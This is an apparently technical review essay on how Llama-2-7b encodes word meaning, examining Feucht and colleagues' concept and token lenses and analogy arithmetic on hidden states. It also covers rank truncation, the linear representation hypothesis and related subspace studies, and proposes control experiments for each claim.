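On its own, the logit lens tends to show what the model expects next, because the final step exists to predict the next token. Suppose that the hidden state at "inals" is (2, 0.5, 3), and that the rows for "birds", "baseball" and "sing" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the scores are 2, 0.5 and 3, so "sing" comes first. It is a reasonable continuation of "I hear the cardinals" but not what the word means. If the concept lens removes the third coordinate first, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and "birds" comes first. The full readout is

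scores = W_U · normalise(L_C h_ℓ)

Feucht and colleagues applied the concept lens to the word "cardinals" in Llama-2-7b. They gave the model prompts that used the word in different senses, multiplied the hidden state at "inals" in each layer by the lens, and converted the result into tokens. Depending on the prompt, the top tokens related to birds, sport or the Catholic Church.

The fragment "inals" is the same in every prompt, so the differences must come from the surrounding text, which the model had already combined with the fragment in these hidden states. The concept lens preserves some of that context. The token lens would probably be less informative, since token heads copy one token at a time and "inals" is only the end of the word.

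Feucht's slides go too far in claiming that the readout lets one "literally see the semantics of a particular hidden state". The hidden state at "inals" can carry the topic of the whole sentence as well as the meaning of the word. A prompt about a baseball game could produce sporting terms at "inals" even if the model had not resolved which meaning of "cardinals" was intended. Applying the readout to other words in the same sentence would help separate these explanations. If "yesterday" also produced "baseball", we would learn little about "cardinals" in particular from the readout at "inals".

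Another limit is that the readout can only return single tokens. "Cardinals" isn't one, so the readout lists related tokens, and a person has to decide whether the list is about birds. The conversion is also unreliable in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the ordinary logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open language models. A meaningless list may therefore come from a poor conversion, even if the hidden state contains the meaning.

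Readouts like this one, from a few well-chosen prompts, show what the lens can bring out but not how often it does so. Measuring that would require many ambiguous words, a fixed rule for scoring the answers, and the same readout from raw hidden states and randomly chosen heads for comparison. For the ordinary logit lens, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* scores the readout on prompts with known answers, calculating the share of prompts at each layer for which the correct token has the highest score. The answers in its main tests are all single tokens, which makes scoring easy but excludes multi-token words like "cardinals".

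## Analogy tests on a language model's hidden states

In November 2025, Feucht and colleagues ran the word2vec analogy test on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b, first unchanged and then multiplied by one of the two lenses. The concept lens raised accuracy on capital cities from 47% to 80%.

### One vector per word

To test Athens − Greece + China, the researchers

1. put the same phrase before every word in the task ("She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece") and ran each phrase through the model separately;
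2. saved the hidden state at the last token of the word, at one chosen layer;
3. multiplied each hidden state by a matrix L;
4. did the arithmetic and looked for the nearest neighbour among all the words in the task.

For two word pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), the analogy is correct if L a′ is the nearest neighbour of

L a − L b + L b′

They tested every pair against every other pair. The four words never appear in the same text, so the model has no chance to solve the analogy itself. Only L changes between the four settings:

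| Setting | Matrix L |
|---|---|
| Raw | None (the hidden state stays as it is) |
| Concept | Sum of the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads |
| Token | Sum of the OV matrices of the top 80 token heads |
| All | Sum of the OV matrices of all 1,024 heads |

The data covered the 14 relations of the word2vec test and 27 tasks from research on function vectors, such as translating a word or naming an athlete's sport.

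The answer in this formula is always the first word of a pair. The word2vec data list the capital before its country, so the model's vectors must produce Beijing from China, the direction that Linzen found harder for word2vec. Low scores on pairs of cities and states would be weak evidence about the hidden states, because a state has several cities but the arithmetic gives only one point for each example pair. The same is true of currencies if several countries use the dinar.

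### Capitals and participles

The token lens produced a similar gain on participle analogies, a task suited to it. On the project's website, Feucht and colleagues give figures of about 30% for raw hidden states and about 80% for the token lens on analogies like code − coding = dance − dancing.

Feucht and colleagues also compared the arithmetic with the model's five-shot accuracy, where the model reads five solved examples and completes a sixth. For capitals, arithmetic with the concept lens was about as accurate as five-shot prompting. The arithmetic did less well on participles, which they call odd because the task seems simpler. They presumably mean less well relative to five-shot prompting, since the token lens also reached about 80% on participles.

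The paper describes five-shot accuracy as the best the model can do on a task, but it isn't a strict upper limit. The prompted model has to produce the answer from its full vocabulary, while the arithmetic only has to pick from the words in the task. The prompt does contain five examples, though, and the arithmetic uses only one. Because the tests differ in these ways, equal scores don't show that both methods recover the same knowledge.

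*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) links vector arithmetic more directly to a model's own behaviour. When GPT2-Medium answers, its later feed-forward layers write a vector that resembles an analogy offset. Adding this vector to the representation of "Poland" makes the model output "Warsaw". The mechanism was specific to tasks that require recalling facts from training. Feucht and colleagues speculate that Athens − Greece, seen through the concept lens, may be the same kind of vector. The two experiments used different models, so testing this would require extracting both vectors from one model and comparing their directions.

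### Input words among the candidates

When the arithmetic failed on participles, the nearest word was often one of the three input words. The search therefore cannot have excluded those words, although word2vec analogy tests usually exclude them.

Leaving these words in makes the test much stricter, because Beijing has to lie closer to the computed point than China does. A lens that only moved every capital closer to its country would not achieve this, because it would shrink the offset from Greece to Athens as well as the one from China to Beijing. So the improvement from 47% to 80% is better evidence of consistent offsets than a similar gain under the usual rule.

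The raw score also looks better next to Linzen's results. When he left the input words in as candidates, his five-neighbour Skip-gram vectors got at most 2% right. The comparison is rough, because his figure covers all 14 relations and his vocabulary was much larger. But the larger vocabulary cannot explain the difference by itself, since Skip-gram's usual error was to return the equivalent of China, and China is a candidate in both tests. Feucht's slides describe the raw results as "pretty okay actually", which seems fair.

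### A short list of candidates

The test is lenient in other respects. Feucht searched "among all the countries/capitals", and the common-capitals category has only 46 words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. The list excludes "Shanghai", "Peking" and "Chinese", any of which might lie closer to the computed point than "Beijing" does. The 506 questions reuse the same 23 pairs, so one badly placed country affects dozens of them.

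With so few candidates, an offset can give the right answer while carrying little information about which capital belongs to which country. It may just move China's vector from the region of countries to the region of capitals, where Beijing is the closest match because it is the capital most similar to China. *Analogies minus analogy test* proposes two separate measures. The first is whether offsets between any country and any capital, such as France and London, point in similar directions. The second is whether correctly matched pairs have more regular offsets than mismatched ones. Applying both before and after the concept lens would show whether the lens makes the pairing clearer or mainly separates capitals from countries.

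Adding several other Chinese cities to the list would be another useful test. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the hidden states would have to distinguish Beijing, as the capital, from other cities in China.

### Which lens works for which relation

Across the 14 word2vec relations, Feucht and colleagues found that the concept lens worked better for semantic relations and the token lens worked better for changes in a word's written form. The table lists the relations that illustrate this pattern and its exceptions, with examples in the order the formula requires.

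| Relation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens − Greece + China = Beijing | Concept lens best |
| Man and woman | son − daughter + mom = dad | Concept lens best |
| Present participle | code − coding + dancing = dance | Token lens best |
| Past tense | coding − coded + danced = dancing | Token lens best |
| Plural nouns | cow − cows + bananas = banana | Both lenses work |
| Plural verbs | search − searches + works = work | Only the token lens works |
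| Adverbs | amazing − amazingly + quickly = quick | Neither lens beats all heads |
| Comparatives | big − bigger + greater = great | Neither lens beats all heads |
| Superlatives | great − greatest + easiest = easy | Neither lens beats all heads |

Each lens does better on the kind of information that its heads copy. If the lenses were just two ways of cleaning up a noisy vector, the same lens would probably do better on both the capital and participle tasks.

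A plural noun such as "cows" differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling, so it makes sense that either lens can solve noun plurals. The concept lens fails on verbs, even though they also add an "-s". Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because "searches" differs from "search" in grammatical agreement, with no real change in meaning.

That explanation is plausible, but the test is less clear because the prefix before each verb, "Here is a random word in English:", does not indicate that "searches" is a verb. If the model read it as a plural noun, the concept lens should have handled it as it handled "cows". The heads were selected using names, which may also be part of the reason. Repeating the test with verbs that are rarely nouns would help separate these explanations.

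Adverbs, comparatives and superlatives are a bigger problem for the account, because neither lens beats the sum of all heads on these relations. Yet Feucht and colleagues give "quick" and "quickly" as an example of a change that the token lens handles well. The token lens may still improve on raw hidden states there, but if summing all 1,024 heads does at least as well, the improvement does not depend on selecting token heads.

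Perhaps these relations need both kinds of information. "Bigger" differs from "big" in meaning as well as in spelling, and the all-heads sum includes both sets of heads. But plural nouns also change in both ways, and either lens is enough for them. A simple check would be to add the two lenses together and see whether their sum matches all heads on comparatives. If it did, the useful information would be in those two sets of heads; otherwise, other heads would have to be contributing.

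### Opposites

Feucht and colleagues did not expect the "opposite" relation to work because they consider it cyclic. This argument applies to true antonyms, which are among the 27 further tasks. But the word2vec pairs all run in the same direction, so a constant offset that removes the negation is possible in principle.

Poor results on this category therefore need another explanation. They may arise because the pairs use different prefixes, as in "unlikely" and "impossible", and so share no common change of spelling that a token lens could isolate. The position of the prefix could also matter. If the tokenizer splits a word into "un" and the rest, the last token may be the same with and without the negation, and a token lens applied there would give similar results for both words. The meaning of the whole word should still be available at that position, but negation might change it by different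 amounts across pairs, since something "unlikely" can still happen while something "impossible" cannot.

### First letters

The paper is inconsistent about tasks involving first letters. In the introduction, Feucht and colleagues give identifying a word's first letter as an example of a surface task on which token heads are much more accurate than raw hidden states. In the appendix, they give capitalising the first letter as an example of a task on which failure is unsurprising. These statements could both be true if the token lens did badly and raw hidden states did even worse.

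Analogies like R − remember + tiger = T probably fail because the token lens keeps the identity of the whole token, which an attention head needs to copy the token exactly. The appendix instead attributes the failure to the relation being many-to-one, but a linear map that kept only the first letter would remove that obstacle.

Tokenisation is another reason. "Waxwing" ends with the token "wing", and a token head reading there would copy "wing", not the "w" at the start of the word. A lens made from such heads should therefore be worse at finding first letters in words with several tokens than in single-token words. It should do better on last letters, which are always in the last token. The further tasks include first, second and last letters, so splitting the existing results by the number of tokens per word would test both predictions.

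### National parks and other facts

For national parks, the arithmetic must yield the state a park is in, such as California for Sequoia National Park. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some relations of this kind are too complex for the model to encode directly in its vectors.

It is unclear why parks are more complex than capitals, since both relations connect a place to a larger place and require geographical knowledge. One difference is that a state can have several parks. Another is that facts about parks are probably rarer in the training text, which would fit the evidence that language models develop linear relations mainly for facts that appear often in training. Llama-2-7b may also not have learned where some of the parks are.

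A fair test would use only parks whose locations the model gives correctly when prompted. If vector arithmetic still failed on those, the model would encode the locations, but not as a constant offset. Failures on other parks would be weak evidence about geometry, because the model may not have learned where those parks are.

### Errors that return an input word

Feucht and colleagues find it hard to interpret the participle errors that return a word from the question. Knowing which word was returned would help, because different words suggest different causes.

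The correct answer to code − coding + dancing is "dance". If the test returns "dancing" instead, the offset from "coding" to "code" was too short or its direction differed too much from that of the offset from "dancing" to "dance". Tokenisation could cause this, because the token heads would read different kinds of fragment for different participles. The last token of "patrolling" is "rolling", whereas the last token of another participle may be the whole word or only its ending.

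If the answer is "code", the lens may have made "coding" and "dancing" too similar. Their difference would then be close to zero, so the computed point would stay near "code". This could happen if the lens responded strongly to the shared "-ing" and only weakly to the rest of each word.

Reporting the rank of the correct answer would also be informative. Zhang and McCoy do this for their sentence analogies, using

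rank = 1 + number of candidates more similar to the computed point

An analogy counts as correct at level k if the correct word's rank is k or less. If "dance" usually came second, behind an input word, the arithmetic would have produced a vector in the right region but still too close to that input word. A rank of 20 would suggest that the offset was wrong altogether. A simple accuracy score would mark both results as wrong without distinguishing them.

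### Distance, layers and prefixes

Feucht and colleagues do not name the distance measure in the paper. The choice could affect the raw baseline more than the lens results. Hidden states from one layer often share a large common component, so they all point in nearly the same direction. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

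Subtracting the average moves the computed point and every candidate by the same amount, so it doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change which candidate is nearest under cosine similarity. If the experiment used cosine similarity, subtracting the average from the raw hidden states might have recovered part of the gain that the paper attributes to the lenses.

The choice of layer is another source of bias. The figure of about 50% for raw capitals comes from the best-scoring layer, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The highest of 32 noisy scores is usually too optimistic. If the scores were independent and equally good on average, the highest would exceed the average by about two standard deviations. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real bias is probably smaller. It should also inflate the lens scores, and it is unlikely to explain a gap of 33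 points. Choosing the layer on half of the countries and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

The prefixes varied by task. Some examples are:

| Task | Phrase before every word |
|---|---|
| Capitals, cities and states | She travelled to |
| Currencies | You will have to pay in |
| Man and woman | Did you talk to her |
| Grammatical relations | Here is a random word in English: |
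| English to French | Voici un mot aléatoire en français: |
| People and their sports | I am a big fan of |

A prefix indicates what kind of word will follow. Without one, accuracy on currencies fell considerably. Feucht and colleagues point out that "real", the Brazilian currency, is hard to recognise as money on its own. Accuracy also fell on many of the 27 further tasks. But on common capitals and nationality adjectives it was slightly higher without a prefix, so the strong result on capitals does not depend on the prefix "She travelled to".

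Some of the prefixes fit only one side of a pair. The French prefix introduces a random word in French, but the researchers also put it before English words such as "discussed". "You will have to pay in" introduces a place when the next word is "Algeria" and a currency when it is "dinar". This may help the model represent both words, but the offset then partly reflects two readings of the prefix. Trying several prefixes for each task would show how much the scores depend on the wording.

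### The missing random-heads control

The all-heads setting shows that not every sum of OV matrices works equally well, at least for the relations where a lens beats it. But it is an imperfect control for the choice of heads, because it also changes how many are included. It sums 1,024 matrices, almost 13 times as many as a lens of 80 heads. Useful contributions may be lost among the rest or cancel out in such a large sum, so a lens could have an advantage just because it includes fewer heads.

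The natural comparison is with many lenses, each built from 80 random heads. Drawing these heads from the same layers as the concept heads would be better still, since perhaps any group of heads from those layers would improve the arithmetic on capitals. The selection of concept heads would account for most of the gain if random lenses from those layers reached, say, 50%, but for little of it if they reached 75%.

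Random controls have changed the interpretation of similar work before. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that random controls gave results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on how language models arrange concepts, and argued that this undermined the paper's conclusions.

The token lens is a partial control because it also contains 80 heads. It does worse than the concept lens on capitals but better on participles, so the number of heads cannot explain the contrast between the lenses. Their different depths still might. Random lenses matched by layer would also control for depth.

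### Other ways to extract a word vector

The hidden state at the end of "She travelled to Athens" is one of many possible vectors for "Athens". In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared three ways of obtaining word vectors from ten models. They presented the word alone, placed it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or averaged its hidden states over 50 sentences from the web. If a word had several tokens, they also averaged the hidden states of those tokens, whereas Feucht and colleagues used only the last token's.

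They then trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of words from each kind of vector. Most properties came from people's ratings or behaviour, such as how concrete a word is or how quickly people recognise it. Probes can appear to succeed by chance, so the main measure was

selectivity = R² with the true values − R² with shuffled values

Adding context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and improved the results for all 58 properties. Averaging over sentences worked better than using the fixed question. Missing context may explain part of the weak parallelogram alignment that Liu and colleagues found in hidden states, since they presented words alone. Two of their models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, are also in this comparison. Missing context can't be the full explanation, because the alignment weakened further when they put the words in a complete analogy.

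Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, reached a different ranking. They compared hidden states with the associations that the same models produced, not with human ones. In the forced-choice task, eight models saw a noun and 16 other words and selected the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, the models named five words that came to mind. The researchers used the responses to calculate how similar each model treated 5,000 nouns as being. They correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between hidden states, after centring the vectors. The correlations, averaged over layers and models, were:

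| Context for the hidden state | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions from one of the two tasks | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Averaging over sentences did worst here. The task instructions might have had an unfair advantage, since the associations came from nearly the same prompts. But the averaged vectors also agreed least with FastText, a separately trained set of word vectors (0.15, compared with 0.21 for the other contexts). Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes different senses and topics, which obscures the word itself.

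The two results are compatible because the measures differ. A trained probe can find the direction that tracks concreteness and ignore whatever the 50 sentences were about. Cosine similarity is not trained and is affected by every direction in the vector. Vector arithmetic resembles cosine similarity in this respect, which gives some support to using a short fixed prefix. This support is only indirect, because neither experiment tested analogies.

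The context also changed which layer best matched forced-choice answers. That layer was about 30% of the way through the model for the three prompts that focus on the word, and about 72% for averaged sentences. In a 32-layer model, these are roughly layers 10 and 23. The best layer in the arithmetic experiment could therefore partly reflect the choice of prefix. Averaging over a few dozen short phrases about places might be a good compromise, because it would reduce the influence of any one phrase while keeping the focus on the word.

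### Newer models

All the arithmetic results come from Llama-2-7b, released in 2023, and the code that Feucht and colleagues published supports only that model. In January 2026, Feucht was unsure whether to expand the work into a full paper. No replication on a newer model seems to have appeared by October 2026.

The tests could be extended fairly easily to Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, because earlier research on copying had already ranked these models' heads. Pythia would be the most informative, because its concept and token heads seem to be less specialised. If Feucht and colleagues are right about why the lenses work, Pythia's concept and token lenses should differ less than Llama-2-7b's in which relations they can solve.

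## How many dimensions the arithmetic needs

Feucht and colleagues measured the concept lens and the token lens and found that both have full rank, so neither discards any of the space's 4,096 dimensions, although the terms "concept subspace" and "token subspace" suggest that each lens keeps only some of them. A single attention head keeps at most 128 dimensions, because that is the maximum rank of its OV matrix. Each lens is a sum of 80 heads, and 32 are enough to cover the whole space if they preserve different directions (32 × 128 = 4,096).

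A full-rank lens only stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it discards no information. Applying its inverse to the output would recover the original hidden state, including information about spelling. Feucht acknowledges in the slides that the concept lens "can't be projecting onto a true subspace", although the paper's conclusion still calls the transformations low-rank.

A full-rank lens cannot create an exact parallelogram, because an invertible map never sends two different vectors to the same point. If Athens − Greece + China equals Beijing after the lens is applied, the two were already equal before. The lens can only make the error smaller relative to the distances between words, as halving the spelling coordinate did in the earlier toy example.

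### Keeping the largest singular values

A lens might have full rank and still do nearly all its work in a few directions. The singular value decomposition makes this precise by writing any matrix as a sum of simple steps:

L = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each step measures how far the hidden state extends along an input direction v, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and writes it along an output direction u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Singular values are listed from largest to smallest by convention, and the rank is the number of non-zero ones. The map from (x, y, z) to (5x, 2y, 0.1z) has singular values 5, 2 and 0.1. Its rank is 3, but replacing 0.1 with zero gives a rank-2 map that behaves almost identically.

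Feucht and colleagues did the same to the concept lens, the token lens and the sum of all heads, setting all but the r largest singular values to zero. They then repeated the arithmetic for a few tasks, using the layer that had worked best for each task at full rank. Accuracy held for r as low as 256, one sixteenth of the dimensions, but it didn't improve. If the smaller directions had still been adding harmful interference, removing them should have helped, so the full lens had presumably shrunk them enough already.

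The researchers conclude that the lenses in effect project hidden states onto a lower-dimensional subspace. But the truncated lens still weights its 256 directions unequally, so the test does not separate the effect of choosing those directions from the effect of weighting them. And 256 dimensions is a lot for so few words. The common-capitals task has 46 words, so their vectors, and all sums such as Athens − Greece + China, together span at most 46 dimensions. For any lens, some 46-dimensional subspace must therefore give exactly the same accuracy as the full lens.

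Finding that subspace requires knowing the words in advance, whereas the top 256 directions come from the model's weights alone. However, random directions would probably serve as well. Take a matrix with 256 rows and 4,096 columns, and fill it with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/256. For any fixed vector,

squared length after the map / squared length before it

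has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/256), or about 0.09. Distances typically change by about 4%, so an analogy goes from right to wrong only if another word was already almost as close as the correct one. Mathematicians know the general result as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The number of dimensions that such a map needs grows with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on how many dimensions they started in.

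Survival at rank 256 is therefore weak evidence that the top directions are special. The rise from 47% to 80% on capitals is not open to this objection, because a random map that roughly preserves distances should leave raw accuracy near 47%. Feucht and colleagues report no comparison with random maps, but several controls would be cheap to run:

| Control | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Apply the full lens, then a random map to 256 dimensions | Do the top singular directions preserve accuracy better than random ones? |
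| Project raw hidden states onto the top 256 input directions, with equal weights | Do the directions help without the lens's weights? |
| Keep only the other 3,840 directions | Does the arithmetic need the top 256 at all? |
| Reduce both the lens and the random map to 16 dimensions | Do the top directions still work when random ones distort distances badly? |

The equal-weights projection is the most direct test of a concept subspace. If it raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to nearly 80%, the lens would work mainly because of the directions it emphasizes, and "concept subspace" would be an accurate name. If accuracy stayed near 47%, "concept weighting" would be a better description.

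### Overlap between the two subspaces

Speaking of a concept subspace and a token subspace also implies that the two differ. At full rank they cannot, since each lens covers the whole space. Only the truncated versions can be compared, and the paper gives no measure of their overlap. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, use a formula that would serve. For two subspaces A and B of dimension r, each with a set of r perpendicular directions of length 1,

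overlap(A, B) = (1/r) × sum of the squared dot products between every direction of A and every direction of B

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The floor and a wall of a room share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 256/4,096, or about 0.06. A value near 0.06 would mean the concept and token subspaces overlap about as much as random subspaces would, while 0.5 would make it hard to call them separate subspaces. The input and output directions need separate measurements, because heads can read from one part of the stream and write to another.

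### The linear representation hypothesis as several claims

The idea that models encode concepts as directions or subspaces is the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version covers every feature a network uses, its weak version only some. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Park, Choe and Veitch gave it three more exact forms in 2024, for concepts that pairs of opposites such as king and queen can define:

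| Form | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | The differences between paired words lie in one shared subspace | queen − king and woman − man lie on the same line |
| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept | A weighted sum of the coordinates gives the gender |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept | A model about to write "king" writes "queen" |

Park and co-authors showed that the right inner product unifies all three. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and theirs makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. They tested Llama-2-7b, the model used in the arithmetic experiments, and found linear representations of gender, translation, plurals, and countries and capitals. But both the proof and the tests concern only the last layer. Golechha and colleagues objected that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly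 perpendicular anyway, so right angles between concepts are weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. One claim is that a relation corresponds to a constant offset, as in the earlier sections. Another is that a property can be decoded as a weighted sum of coordinates. A third is that a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, and a fourth is that a feature occupies a subspace of several dimensions. Researchers often treat these claims as interchangeable, partly because a computer stores an offset and a probe's weights both as 4,096 numbers.

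Offsets and probes change differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose that an offset and a probe are both (1, 1), so the probe gives x + y for a hidden state (x, y). If we double the first coordinate of every hidden state, the offset becomes (2, 1). The probe must become (½, 1) to give the same readings as before, because ½ × 2x + y = x + y. The offset and the probe now point in different directions, although no information has changed.

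Yao and colleagues also note that any invertible linear map preserves rank and exact offset relations. Rotations and uniform rescaling also preserve cosine similarity and nearest neighbours, but unequal stretching can change them. The concept lens is an invertible map that stretches unequally, so on this account it doesn't affect whether offsets are constant, but it does change the measure of closeness used as evidence for that claim. The finding that "Beijing" is the nearest word therefore depends on both the hidden states and how distance is measured. The lens's distance measure isn't arbitrary, since it comes from heads that the model uses to copy words, but a different set of heads would give a different measure.

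The arithmetic results bear most directly on the displacement claim, and through it on the subspace form of Park and co-authors. Constant offsets lie on a shared line, so they satisfy the subspace form. But offsets of very different lengths along one line would also satisfy it, and they would put the computed point in the wrong place. The results don't test the measurement or intervention forms, because Feucht and colleagues trained no probe for these relations and did not use an offset to change the model's output.

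The survey also recommends that any claim of linearity name its model, layer, feature and data, and gives examples of how much these details matter. Linear probes on a model trained to play Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling the player's own stones from the opponent's. GloVe's accuracy on analogies fell from 75% on one test set to under 30% on another with a wider range of relations. By this standard, the result for capitals is a claim about the last token of 46 place names at one layer of Llama-2-7b.

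### Three experiments that found few dimensions

Other researchers have looked for low-dimensional structure by fitting it to data. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 solved examples of a relation, such as country to capital, followed by a new query. The prompts covered 34 relations. In corrupted versions, the examples no longer followed a consistent relation. At the last position in layer 30, the researchers looked for directions in which the hidden state varied together with the correct answer, whose first token they represented by its vector in the unembedding matrix. The strongest 73 directions accounted for 98% of this shared variation (the sum of the squared singular values). They then copied only that part of the clean hidden state into the corrupted run:

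patched state = corrupted state + P(clean state − corrupted state)

Here P is a true projection onto the 73 directions. The results were:

| Part copied from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The fitted 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the lost accuracy. Accuracy with an intact prompt was 66.0%. Tang and colleagues also tried to make the model answer according to a different relation by swapping in the hidden state from another prompt. Swapping the fitted subspace worked in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension and 3.3% for one fitted to unrelated tasks. The truncation test lacks this kind of control.

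It is less certain what the 73 dimensions contain. In this experiment, a "concept" is a relation, such as that between a country and its capital, rather than the meaning of a word. But the researchers fitted the subspace to the output vectors of the answers, and layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer network. The clean hidden state may already encode "Paris" by then, so the patch could transfer the answer rather than the relation. Patching from a prompt about a different country would distinguish the two. The model would name the capital of the country in its own prompt if the patch transferred the relation, and the other country's capital if it transferred the answer.

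The other 4,023 dimensions also carry some information about the task. In a further test, Tang and colleagues measured how solved examples changed the hidden state, then added parts of that change to a run without examples. When the change came from one example, adding the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy, compared with 51% for the part inside. With twelve examples, the figures were 58% and about 66%. Tang and colleagues therefore call the subspace the dominant, but not the only, carrier of the task.

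Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four models. For each level, they estimated a linear map from the hidden state of the child ("Osaka") to that of the parent ("Japan"), using the model's response to small changes in its input. They then inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the hidden states of places. One test checked whether the correct parent's direction had the largest dot product with the child. In another, they edited the child's hidden state, for example by subtracting "part of France" from "Paris" and adding "part of Germany", to see whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. They fitted and tested the maps on different branches, such as Europe and Asia, and used only facts that the model already got right.

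In Llama-3.1-8B, the first test succeeded in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the subject area, and the edits in 35% to 67%. Scores peaked when the inverse map had a rank of about 150 to 250, and extra dimensions lowered them. This peak may partly reflect the method, so it is not necessarily better evidence than the plateau in the lens experiment. Inverting a matrix turns each singular value σ into 1/σ, so a direction with a value of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Small singular values are often poorly estimated, and removing them can help even when the information is spread over many dimensions.

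The comparison between subject areas matters more for the idea of a single concept subspace. Maps fitted to one area, such as places, often identified parents in another, such as organisms, but edits usually failed there and the subspaces overlapped less. This suggests that different kinds of meaning occupy partly different directions. The top 256 directions of the concept lens could contain several smaller subspaces. Testing which directions the arithmetic needs for capitals and which it needs for family words would show whether the lens combines such subspaces.

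Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, worked with only 30 directions. They gave six models prompts with five solved examples, for six tasks including antonyms and capitals, and applied principal component analysis to the hidden states. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The 30 strongest accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation. For each direction and layer, the researchers then fitted

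answer = α × query + β × separator + constant

where the separator is a token between a query and its answer, and each term is the position of that token along the direction. Averaged over the three best fits, R² was between 0.65 and 0.99 for each model and task. It fell to 0.02 or less when the researchers shuffled the answers.

These fits are so good that they could reflect something simpler than meaning, such as each token's position in the prompt. A query, its separator and its answer would have similar values along a direction that tracked position, and shuffling the answers would destroy that match too. Lee and Vijayan also replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, which brought R² close to zero, but those tokens may have come from different positions. Shuffling answers only among examples at the same position would be a stricter control. The equation is also looser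 than parallelogram arithmetic, because it rescales the query and lets the separator vary.

They then disturbed the final separator in four of the models along either the three best-fitting or the three worst-fitting directions. In three models, disturbing the best-fitting directions changed the answer at least 96% of the time, compared with 1% to 25% for the worst-fitting. In Gemma-3-27b-it, disturbing the best-fitting directions changed the answer 70% of the time for sports and 72% for capitals, but only 9% for products and their companies, barely above the 6% for the worst-fitting directions. Because the experiment counts any change of answer, it shows that the model is sensitive to these directions, but not that it uses them for the proposed sum.

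### Circles, spirals and onions

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. According to the survey, Engels and co-authors found that GPT-2-small and Mistral-7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A constant offset r cannot represent the step from each day to the next, because seven steps return to the starting day, which means 7r = 0 and r must be zero. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday − Monday + Thursday lies 1.69 from Friday but only 0.87 from Thursday, so the nearest day is Thursday, which was already in the question. A rotation by about 51 degrees takes every day to the next, so the relation "next day" is still linear, but it requires a matrix rather than an offset.

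Researchers have since found other shapes. The survey lists spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the elements of the periodic table. Most of its non-linear examples come from a model's last layer, while the clearest linear ones come from intermediate layers. This is a difficulty for the theory, whose proofs cover only the last layer, and the survey treats it as an open problem.

Yao and colleagues reply that a circle is compatible with linearity because it lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. But any seven points fit into a seven-dimensional subspace whatever their shape, so the reply is informative only if the subspace has far fewer dimensions than there are points and the model uses it. The days and months meet both conditions, since two dimensions are enough for the seven or twelve points and there is evidence that the model uses the plane in its computation.

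Onion-like representations are harder to separate using subspaces. Csordás and co-authors found that small recurrent networks encoded a token's position in concentric layers, at different magnitudes. A subspace that contains a vector also contains every multiple of it, so no projection can keep one layer and discard the next. However, these networks were not transformers, and the finding concerns position in a sequence rather than word meaning.

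Defenders can also retreat to the weak hypothesis, that only some features are linear. The survey argues that no counterexample could refute this hypothesis, because its supporters can always say that the nonlinear feature wasn't one of the "some".

The circles show that a concept subspace for word meaning can exist even where parallelogram arithmetic fails. The 27 further tasks of Feucht and colleagues include one that pairs an item with the next one, such as May with June. If Llama-2-7b also arranges months in a circle, the arithmetic will fail for most pairs of months even if the lens isolates their meaning perfectly. Applying the lens, fitting a rotation to some of the months, and testing it on the rest would show whether the subspace contains meaning that offsets can't capture.

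## Patching experiments on word meaning and relations

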